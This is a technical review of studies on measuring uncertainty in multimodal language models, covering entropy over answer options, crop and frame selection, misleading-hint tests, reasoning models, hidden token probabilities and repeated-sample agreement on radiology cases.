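Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether models choose "None of the above" when no other option fits an everyday photograph. Their benchmark, HumbleBench, has 22,831 questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Every question has four specific options and "None of the above", which is correct for 14.6% of questions. The study records only the options that models choose, not their probabilities, so it can't show whether entropy rises when the right answer is missing.

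| Model | Accuracy when a specific option is right | Chose "none" when it was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.6% | 51.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 38.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.0% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| Cambrian-8B | 53.9% | 65.3% | 28.6% |

Qwen3-VL-235B was the best of the 27 models at picking a specific right answer, but it failed to choose "none" in about two-thirds of the cases where no other option was right. Cambrian-8B correctly identified the most of these cases, partly because it chose "none" so often. The position of the "none" option mattered little. Shuffling the options lowered the average rate at which 20 open models correctly chose "none" only from 25.7% to 24.2%.

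Five people answered a sample of the questions. When "none" was the right answer, they chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with at most 52.5% for any model on the same questions, though the human figure is based on only 40 answers. People were no better than the strongest models at picking specific right answers, so their advantage was in recognizing when none of the listed answers was right.

Telling the 20 open models to choose "none" when the visual evidence was insufficient mostly made them choose it more often, without making them better at recognizing when it was right. The rate of correct rejections rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, but the rate of wrong ones also rose, from 5.2% to 11.2%. Tong and colleagues calculated how well each model separated questions where "none" was right from those where it was wrong, regardless of how often it chose "none" overall. This ability clearly declined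 in ten models and clearly improved in two.

Two further tests show that recognising a useless image and recognising that the right answer is missing from the options are different skills. When the researchers replaced every image with random noise, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none" on 90.5% of the questions. When they kept the image and deleted the right answer, it chose "none" on only 28.9%. VILA1.5 chose "none" on just 12.7% of the noise images. It still gave the original right answer on 40.6% of the questions, about twice the rate expected from guessing among five options, so it must have inferred many of the answers from the wording alone.

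When the options include "none", low entropy could mean that the model is sure of a specific answer or sure that every specific answer is wrong. Evaluators have to report the probability of the "none" label separately to distinguish these cases.

### Choosing the crop with the lowest entropy

Researchers can test whether uncertainty responds to visual evidence by changing the image and keeping the question and options the same. In *Training-free Uncertainty Guidance for Complex Visual Tasks with MLLMs*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) divided high-resolution images into small crops and showed each crop to LLaVA-OneVision-7B with the original question. Entropy was clearly lower for crops that contained the object the question was about than for crops that didn't.

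They turned this finding into a way of searching an image:

1. Slide a square window over the image, with sides one-sixth as long as the image's shorter side, and move it by half its width each time.
2. Give the model the full image, one crop and the question, and measure the entropy of its answer.
3. Repeat for every crop and keep the one with the lowest entropy.
4. Ask the question again with the chosen crop to get the final answer.

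On multiple-choice questions, the score is full-vocabulary entropy averaged over the answer letter and the token that ends the reply. If the model is almost certain to stop after the letter, the entropy at the end token is close to zero. The average is then about half the entropy at the letter, so it would rank the crops in nearly the same order as the letter's entropy alone. Option entropy should also suit this task, because every crop has the same question and the same number of options.

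For long videos, the method scores 256 frames one at a time and answers from the eight with the lowest entropy. The baseline uses eight evenly spaced frames.

| Model | V\*Bench (small objects) | HR-Bench 8K (very large images) | Video-MME (videos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 74.4% → 86.9% | 58.4% → 68.9% | 53.9% → 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9% → 81.7% | 53.1% → 66.3% | 53.7% → 59.8% |
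| InternVL2.5-8B | 71.7% → 91.1% | 58.0% → 73.6% | 57.8% → 60.6% |

Zooming in could help no matter which crop the method picks, so these gains alone don't show that entropy picks good crops. A better test kept InternVL2.5-8B as the answering model and changed only the model that scored the crops. Accuracy on V\*Bench was 75.4% with a 1B model scoring the crops, 91.1% with the 8B model itself and 92.0% with a 26B model. The zooming was the same each time, so the choice of crop accounts for the difference.

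The method needs one run for every candidate crop, and an average V\*Bench image yields roughly 170 crops, although the software can reuse its calculations for the full image. The selected crop's entropy is also a poor estimate of the model's uncertainty. It is the lowest of many values, so it will tend to be too low, and some crops may lower entropy by making a wrong answer look obvious. An evaluator who wants an uncertainty score for the final answer would have to calibrate it on answers produced by the whole search.

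Lower entropy didn't always lead to a better answer. On short Video-MME clips with subtitles, choosing the lowest-entropy frames reduced InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy from 70.9% to 69.2%. The method also did worse than several competitors on MLVU, another video benchmark. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to questions that ask how many times an action occurs. Frames that each make the model confident may all show the most obvious occurrence and miss the rest.

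Entropy alone can't show when an event happens in a video, because a confident "no" has the same low entropy as a confident "yes". The lowest-entropy moment might be one where the event is plainly absent. Researchers instead asked the model about each stretch of video with the options "A. yes" and "B. no", and scored the stretch by the probability of A minus the probability of B. On one benchmark, this raised the average overlap between LLaVA-OneVision-7B's predicted times and the true ones from 10.4% to 46.8%.

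### Generated views and spatial questions

Unlike a crop, a generated view may show things that were never there. Jha and colleagues studied MindJourney, a system that answers spatial questions by generating views of a scene as if a camera had moved or turned. A model scores each view for helpfulness and keeps the best. They compared this selection with choosing views at random, and tracked InternVL3-14B's entropy over the answer texts on 50 questions from SAT-Real, a set of 150 spatial questions about real images.

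Adding either random views or views selected by MindJourney lowered the average entropy compared with using no extra views. Random views lowered it more, whatever the number of views. On right answers, random views again gave lower entropy than MindJourney's when the model received more views. On wrong answers, entropy rose steadily as the researchers added random views, as a good uncertainty score should, but followed no clear trend with MindJourney's views.

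Jha and colleagues describe the lower entropy with random views as better calibration, but entropy can't show calibration without accuracy. The split into right and wrong answers is better evidence, but extra views also change which questions the model gets right. If a hard question goes from wrong to right, it moves from one group to the other, and both averages can change even if no other question's entropy does.

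The researchers measured accuracy on all 150 questions. The table shows results for views one search step from the original image. ViSA, the researchers' own method, generates specific claims about what changed between two views, checks them against the images and keeps the views with the best-supported claims.

| Extra views kept | Random | MindJourney | ViSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
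| 1 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| 3 | 64.0% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Random views produced lower entropy than MindJourney's but no higher accuracy. Their accuracies differ by at most two questions out of 150, so the results don't show that MindJourney was better either. Some of the large improvement from adding any views may come from correcting a systematic mistake in how the model read the original questions. Jha and colleagues describe SAT-Real's questions as binary choices, and the model's 41% accuracy without added views is below the 50% expected from guessing.

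The views were less useful on MMSI-Bench, which has four options per question and depends more on fine detail. On 162 questions, accuracy was 27.2% without extra views and between 25.9% and 35.8% with them, and it did not rise consistently with the number of views. The researchers suspect that the generated images lose the details needed to answer these questions. The study measured entropy only on SAT-Real, but it would be useful to measure it on MMSI-Bench too, because a fall in entropy there would probably make the model seem more reliable than it is.

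### How much of the certainty comes from the image

A model can be certain for reasons unrelated to the image. Suppose the question is what colour a banana is, and the photograph shows a blue one. A model that relies on common knowledge will answer "yellow" with low entropy.

*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested entropy on pairs of images that share a question. One image agrees with common knowledge and the other contradicts it. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, full-vocabulary entropy averaged over the answer had an AUROC of 0.83 on the ordinary images and 0.48 on the contradictory ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the values were 0.68 and 0.45. Changing only the image made entropy slightly worse than chance, so much of its value on the ordinary images must have depended on common knowledge being right.

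Their remedy measures how much the image reduces entropy:

image information = entropy without the image − entropy with the image

Removing the whole image also removes irrelevant background, so the final method hides only the patches that received the most attention as the model produced its answer. It then combines the two measurements into one score:

uncertainty = entropy with the full image − α × (entropy with patches hidden − entropy with the full image)

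The weight α sets how much the image information counts. Suppose hiding the important patches raises one answer's entropy from 0.3 to 0.35 nats and another's from 0.4 to 1.2. Entropy on the full image alone makes the first answer look safer. With α = 1, the scores are 0.25 and −0.4, so the second looks safer because its certainty depends on what the image shows.

| AUROC | LLaVA, ordinary images | LLaVA, contradictory images | Qwen, ordinary images | Qwen, contradictory images |
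|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Image information from hidden patches | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Combined score | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

On questions with free-text answers, the combined score kept entropy's performance on ordinary images and recovered much of the performance entropy lost on contradictory ones. On CVBench, the study's only multiple-choice benchmark, the combined score beat the best competing method on all four models, but by only 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points of AUROC. That comparison didn't include plain entropy. The combined score was also much faster than a competing method that samples repeated answers, taking 0.73 seconds per question instead of 13.6 with LLaVA on the paired images.

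An evaluator could make the same comparison with option entropy by running each question once with the image and once without it. But the difference in entropy can miss an image's influence. If a model answering a two-option question gives A 90% without the image and B 90% with it, the entropy is the same both times and the image information is zero, even though the image reversed the answer. Comparing the two sets of option probabilities directly would catch this. For example, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them would be 1.76 nats. Both measures can show that the image affected the model's probabilities, but not that the model read the image correctly.

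### A single false hint

In *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024) kept the image the same and changed the text. They recorded each model's answer to a multiple-choice or true-or-false question, then asked again with an added sentence such as "The true answer is" followed by a wrong option. The misleading rate is the share of originally right answers that became wrong.

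Across nine datasets, 12 open models switched away from 65% of their right answers after one such hint. The researchers then built a benchmark of about 2,500 questions, selected because hints had misled at least six of the 12 models on them. On these questions, direct hints succeeded 67% of the time and indirect hints, which don't name an answer, 81%. For a picture of a blue bus, one indirect hint was that blue buses are rare in cities. Hints still succeeded about 70% of the time when the models were warned about misleading information.

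The image stays the same throughout, so the added text must cause the change. Dang and colleagues use the misleading rate as a measure of uncertainty, and they found that it was higher for questions where repeated answers agreed less. For about half of the most misleading questions, fewer than 62% of 20 repeated answers agreed. But a change of answer doesn't show that the model was uncertain to begin with, because a model trained to follow instructions may also switch from a high-confidence answer when it treats the hint as reliable information from the user.

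Option entropy may not reveal the switch, because it stays the same if the right and wrong options trade probabilities. Comparing the probabilities before and after the hint would show the reversal, but a system given only the question with the hint can't make that comparison.

Fine-tuning on 2,000 examples with misleading hints cut the misleading rate to 7% for direct hints and 33% for indirect ones. It also raised the agreement among repeated answers to highly misleading questions by about 29 percentage points. Greater agreement would normally mean lower entropy, so an evaluator would need to check whether the fine-tuned model had also become more confident in its remaining errors.

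## Models that reason before answering and models that hide their probabilities

An evaluator can compute option entropy from one run if the answer letter comes straight after the question and the letters' probabilities are available. But many newer models write out their reasoning before the letter, and many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities.

### When the reasoning already names the answer

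Suppose a model is given a photograph of a bird and writes a paragraph of reasoning that ends with "so the answer must be B". At the answer position, B then has a probability close to 100% because the preceding text names it. The low entropy shows only that the model is repeating its own conclusion, which it would also do if the conclusion were wrong.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found this problem with text-only questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had registered a plan to test the calibration of token probabilities, but an answer named in the reasoning biased the probabilities of the final letter. They therefore reported that test only in an appendix and relied on the confidence that models stated in their replies.

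After a model has reasoned, the entropy of its answer can be extremely low. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) studies models that zoom in on parts of a high-resolution photograph while they reason. On V\*Bench, the average full-vocabulary entropy was 0.229 for reasoning tokens and 0.522 for the tokens that set the borders of the zoomed area, but only 0.006 for answer tokens.

Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models in the study, got 12% of these questions wrong. By the Hellman-Raviv bound, a calibrated model with that error rate would have an average entropy of at least 0.17 nats at the answer letter, nearly 30 times the reported figure. The reported average also includes any other tokens in the answer, which may be more predictable than the letter, but the answers would have to be about 28 tokens long for this to explain the difference.

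Much of the uncertainty came earlier, when the model chose which region of the image to zoom into. About 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers followed a zoom into a region without the necessary evidence. The entropy of the tokens that set the region's borders is still only an indirect sign of a wrong answer, because moving a border by a few pixels changes the tokens but hardly changes the picture.

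### Entropy over the whole response

*Don't Blink* compares entropy averaged over the answer alone with entropy averaged over the whole response, including the reasoning. It tests three reasoning models on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: MathVista, which has mathematical problems with images; HallusionBench, which has yes-or-no questions about images, some of them altered to mislead; and MMMU-Pro. The table gives average entropies in bits for right and wrong answers.

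| Model | Benchmark | Answer only, right / wrong | Whole response, right / wrong | AUROC, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HallusionBench | 0.137 / 0.249 | 0.393 / 0.687 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MathVista | 0.263 / 0.278 | 0.462 / 0.576 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMMU-Pro | 0.289 / 0.441 | 0.582 / 0.717 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 0.395 / 0.389 | 0.305 / 0.446 | 0.76 |
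| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 0.266 / 0.285 | 0.350 / 0.438 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU-Pro | 0.321 / 0.419 | 0.440 / 0.586 | 0.74 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | 0.096 / 0.055 | 0.369 / 0.537 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MathVista | 0.113 / 0.101 | 0.398 / 0.591 | 0.73 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MMMU-Pro | 0.049 / 0.035 | 0.534 / 0.697 | 0.71 |

Whole-response entropy was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones in all nine rows. Answer-only entropy was significantly higher for wrong answers in only three rows, all with Qwen models. For GLM on HallusionBench, answer-only entropy was significantly lower for wrong answers, so selecting low-entropy answers would have favoured wrong ones.

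These results cover only replies that finished normally. They exclude 125 of Qwen3-VL-2B's 300 replies on MMMU-Pro, which reached the length limit. A real system would have to handle those replies too.

Low entropy over the whole response doesn't show that the model used the image, so *Don't Blink* also measures attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's calculation at the current position. Between the first reasoning token and the last answer token, the total weight on the image fell by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and benchmark. In one pair of nearly identical questions, GLM gave a correct answer about a map and a wrong one about an altered version of it. Its entropy-based confidence was similar for both, at 90% and 87%, but its attention to the image lasted longer for the correct answer.

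Low attention to the image was a warning sign on only some tasks. Among the most confident answers on MMMU-Pro, 20% to 40% of the low-attention ones were wrong, compared with at most 6% of the others. On MathVista, none of the confident low-attention answers were wrong, perhaps because a model can read the numbers from a diagram early and then calculate without attending to it again. These low-attention groups contain only two to eight answers per model. When the researchers added attention to an entropy-based predictor, fitted it on one benchmark and tested it on another, AUROC improved in only 4 of 18 tests.

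### Before the reasoning, or across several runs

One alternative is to compute option entropy before the model starts to reason, using a prompt that makes the option letter the next token. This takes one run and estimates how uncertain the model is when it has to answer immediately. Reasoning may then resolve that uncertainty. For example, a model may at first assign similar probabilities to four possible areas of a shape, then work out the correct one. High entropy before reasoning can therefore mean that the question needs reasoning, and is a weaker sign that the final answer will be wrong.

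Another is to let the model reason several times from the start, with random sampling, and compute the entropy of the final answers. This estimates how much the answer depends on the line of reasoning the model happens to follow. Suppose ten runs on a four-option question give B seven times, C twice and A once:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

Dividing the total entropy of 0.80 nats by ln 4 gives a normalised entropy of 0.58. At the final letter of each run, the entropy might be only 0.01 nats. The identity used earlier for option orders also applies to reasoning runs, so the total entropy is the average entropy within runs plus the disagreement between them. In this example, almost all of the 0.80 nats is disagreement, which can't be measured from a single run.

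Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If one of the seven Bs had been a C, the entropy would be 0.90 nats, and if one of the Cs had been a B, it would be 0.64. Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy because they miss improbable answers. A standard correction takes the number of different answers observed, subtracts one and divides by twice the number of runs, which adds 0.10 nats here.

As with different option orders, a mistake that the model repeats in every run gives an entropy of zero.

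### A second attempt when entropy is high

Uncertainty can also determine when to ask a model again. Sun tested this on DeepSeek-v3.2, using 12,032 ten-option text questions from MMLU-Pro. The stated rule was to ask again if the option entropy was above 0.8 nats or the top-option probability was below 0.6. The second prompt contained the question, the model's first reply and an instruction to discard that reply and work out the answer from first principles.

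| Questions | Share of total | Accuracy, first attempt | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again | 61.1% | 42.6% | 80.8% |
| Accepted | 38.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| All | 100% | 60.7% | 84.0% |

The method used 1.61 times as many model calls as a single attempt. It corrected 2,912 wrong answers and turned 107 right answers into wrong ones. Asking every question twice raised accuracy only a little further, to 84.35%.

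The first attempts were unusually poor, which left a lot of room for improvement. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 14% in history and 16% in law, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The much older Llama-3-70B scored 57% and 40% when it reasoned step by step. Some of the gain probably came from fixing whatever had gone wrong in those subjects. Where the first attempts were better, the gains were small. Qwen3-235B improved from 81.4% to 82.6% after a second attempt at 65% of the questions, and DeepSeek-v3.2 improved from 91.13% to 91.18% on the easier MMLU. DeepSeek's reasoning version got 24% of its first answers wrong, yet its average entropy was 0.25 nats, compared with 1.13 for the ordinary version.

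The rule also probably did not use ordinary option entropy. Entropy is never lower than the negative logarithm of the top option's probability, and the two are equal only when the probability is split evenly among some of the options and the rest have none. Sun's averages for these two quantities on correctly answered questions match to six decimal places, so the quantities must have been equal on essentially every one of those questions. A softmax over real logits would almost never split the probability that evenly.

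The share of questions asked again shows a similar pattern. Sun tried 16 pairs of thresholds, which produced only three different shares: 52.8%, 61.1% and 76.3%. Every pair with a top-probability threshold of 0.6 produced 76.3%, so the main result of 61.1% must have used a lower top-probability threshold. Elsewhere, the paper gives the main thresholds as 1.3 nats for entropy and 0.4 for top probability.

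One possible explanation is that the first replies discussed several options by letter. A model often assigns a letter a probability close to 1 as it writes it, so collecting these probabilities from different places in the reply and rescaling them would give an even split. Whatever the rule measured, it did identify answers that were much more likely to be wrong. The experiment is good evidence for selective second attempts, but weaker evidence for using option entropy to select them.

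### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its logits. Companies that provide models through an API decide what to return, and they can change it between releases.

Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). A user later reported that they had stopped working for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and the reply was that 3.x models intentionally no longer return token probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

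OpenAI's reasoning models have not returned token probabilities since o1-preview, according to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. But in tests that developers posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the token they wrote when reasoning was switched off. Requests for two or more alternative tokens caused errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 returned 20 in a later test. Another developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that they received no probabilities when the reply had to follow a fixed data format.

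Azad and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that don't provide token probabilities. Sun received 20 token probabilities per position from DeepSeek, but Michael and colleagues could not get usable probabilities from the DeepSeek models they tested. These reports cover models up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, so users of newer models can check with a test request before relying on option entropy.

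If an interface returns only the probability of the chosen letter, an evaluator can still bound the entropy. Suppose that letter has a probability of 70% on a four-option question and the other letters share the rest. The entropy is 0.61 nats if one other letter has the remaining 30% and 0.94 nats if all three have equal shares.

### Asking for a likelihood for each option

A model can also state a likelihood for each option in its reply, and an evaluator can rescale these numbers to sum to one and compute their entropy. Azad and colleagues compared stated likelihoods with actual token probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, which provides both. The last column below gives the model's accuracy on each full benchmark, which may differ from its accuracy on the smaller samples used in this comparison.

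| Benchmark | Questions compared | Rank correlation | Average token probability | Average stated likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 112 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 68.2% |
| MathVision | 65 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 24.4% |
| MMMU | 36 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 52.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 119 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 26.0% |
| ScienceQA | 120 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 71.5% |

The average rank correlation between stated likelihoods and token probabilities is 0.41. On MMMU-Pro it is 0.06, so the two were almost unrelated there. Azad and colleagues describe the overall agreement as moderate to strong, which fits MMMU and ScienceQA but not the two hardest benchmarks.

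Stated likelihoods can be useful even when they match token probabilities poorly. If both averages refer to the chosen option, as their size suggests, the average stated likelihood was much closer to the model's accuracy on AI2D and ScienceQA. Stated likelihoods may therefore be better calibrated than token probabilities on those datasets, while ranking individual answers differently.

The researchers then used stated likelihoods to build prediction sets for models without token probabilities. Their results for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 list exactly the same average set sizes for all six benchmarks, even though MMMU-Pro is much harder than ScienceQA. This is almost certainly a mistake in the table, so those results can't show whether stated likelihoods work as a substitute for token probabilities.

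Michael and colleagues also gave 11 models text-only questions and asked for the likelihood of each option. Across all their tests, including some without answer options, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. In one test, models estimated a person's age at death and the chance that the estimate was close enough. The stated chance was a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases for non-reasoning models and 61% for reasoning models. Despite the rounding, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for non-reasoning models.

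### Repeated answers on ultrasound cases

Counting how often a model repeats the same answer across samples requires neither token probabilities nor the model's own rating of its confidence. The benchmark comparisons showed that this method adds little to token entropy on short answers, but it still works when token probabilities are hidden or come after written reasoning.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested entropy over answer options on 94 teaching cases with five options each. Every case included ultrasound images, and some also had other scans. Three reasoning models and GPT-4o answered each case 20 times at temperature 1. The entropy score was one minus the normalised entropy of the 20 answers, so higher scores meant more agreement.

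They also tested the confidence stated in the first run and the share of runs that gave the most common answer. For a combined score, they multiplied each option's share of the answers by the average confidence stated for it and took the highest result. The table gives AUROC, with accuracy based on the most common answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy of answers | Share of most common answer | Stated confidence, first run | Combined score |
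|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Entropy separated right from wrong answers better than chance for the three reasoning models, but not clearly for GPT-4o. With 94 cases, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of each value, so most differences between the scores are too small to interpret. Han and colleagues developed the combined score on these same cases, so its small lead needs confirmation on new ones.

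Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. GPT-4o's answers agreed about as often as Gemini's, but it diagnosed fewer than half the cases correctly, so it must often have repeated the same wrong diagnosis.

The entropy-based score had a lower calibration error than the share of the most common answer for all four models. This may be only because the entropy-based score is lower, which helps when models are overconfident. With five options, the 7, 2 and 1 split from the earlier example gives an entropy-based score of 0.50, compared with 0.70 for the most common answer's share. The entropy-based score isn't an estimate of the chance of being right, so its calibration could easily get worse with a more accurate model or a different number of options.

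Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results. GPT-5 took an average of 16 minutes per case for ten sequential runs and 29 minutes for twenty. GPT-4o took about one minute for ten.
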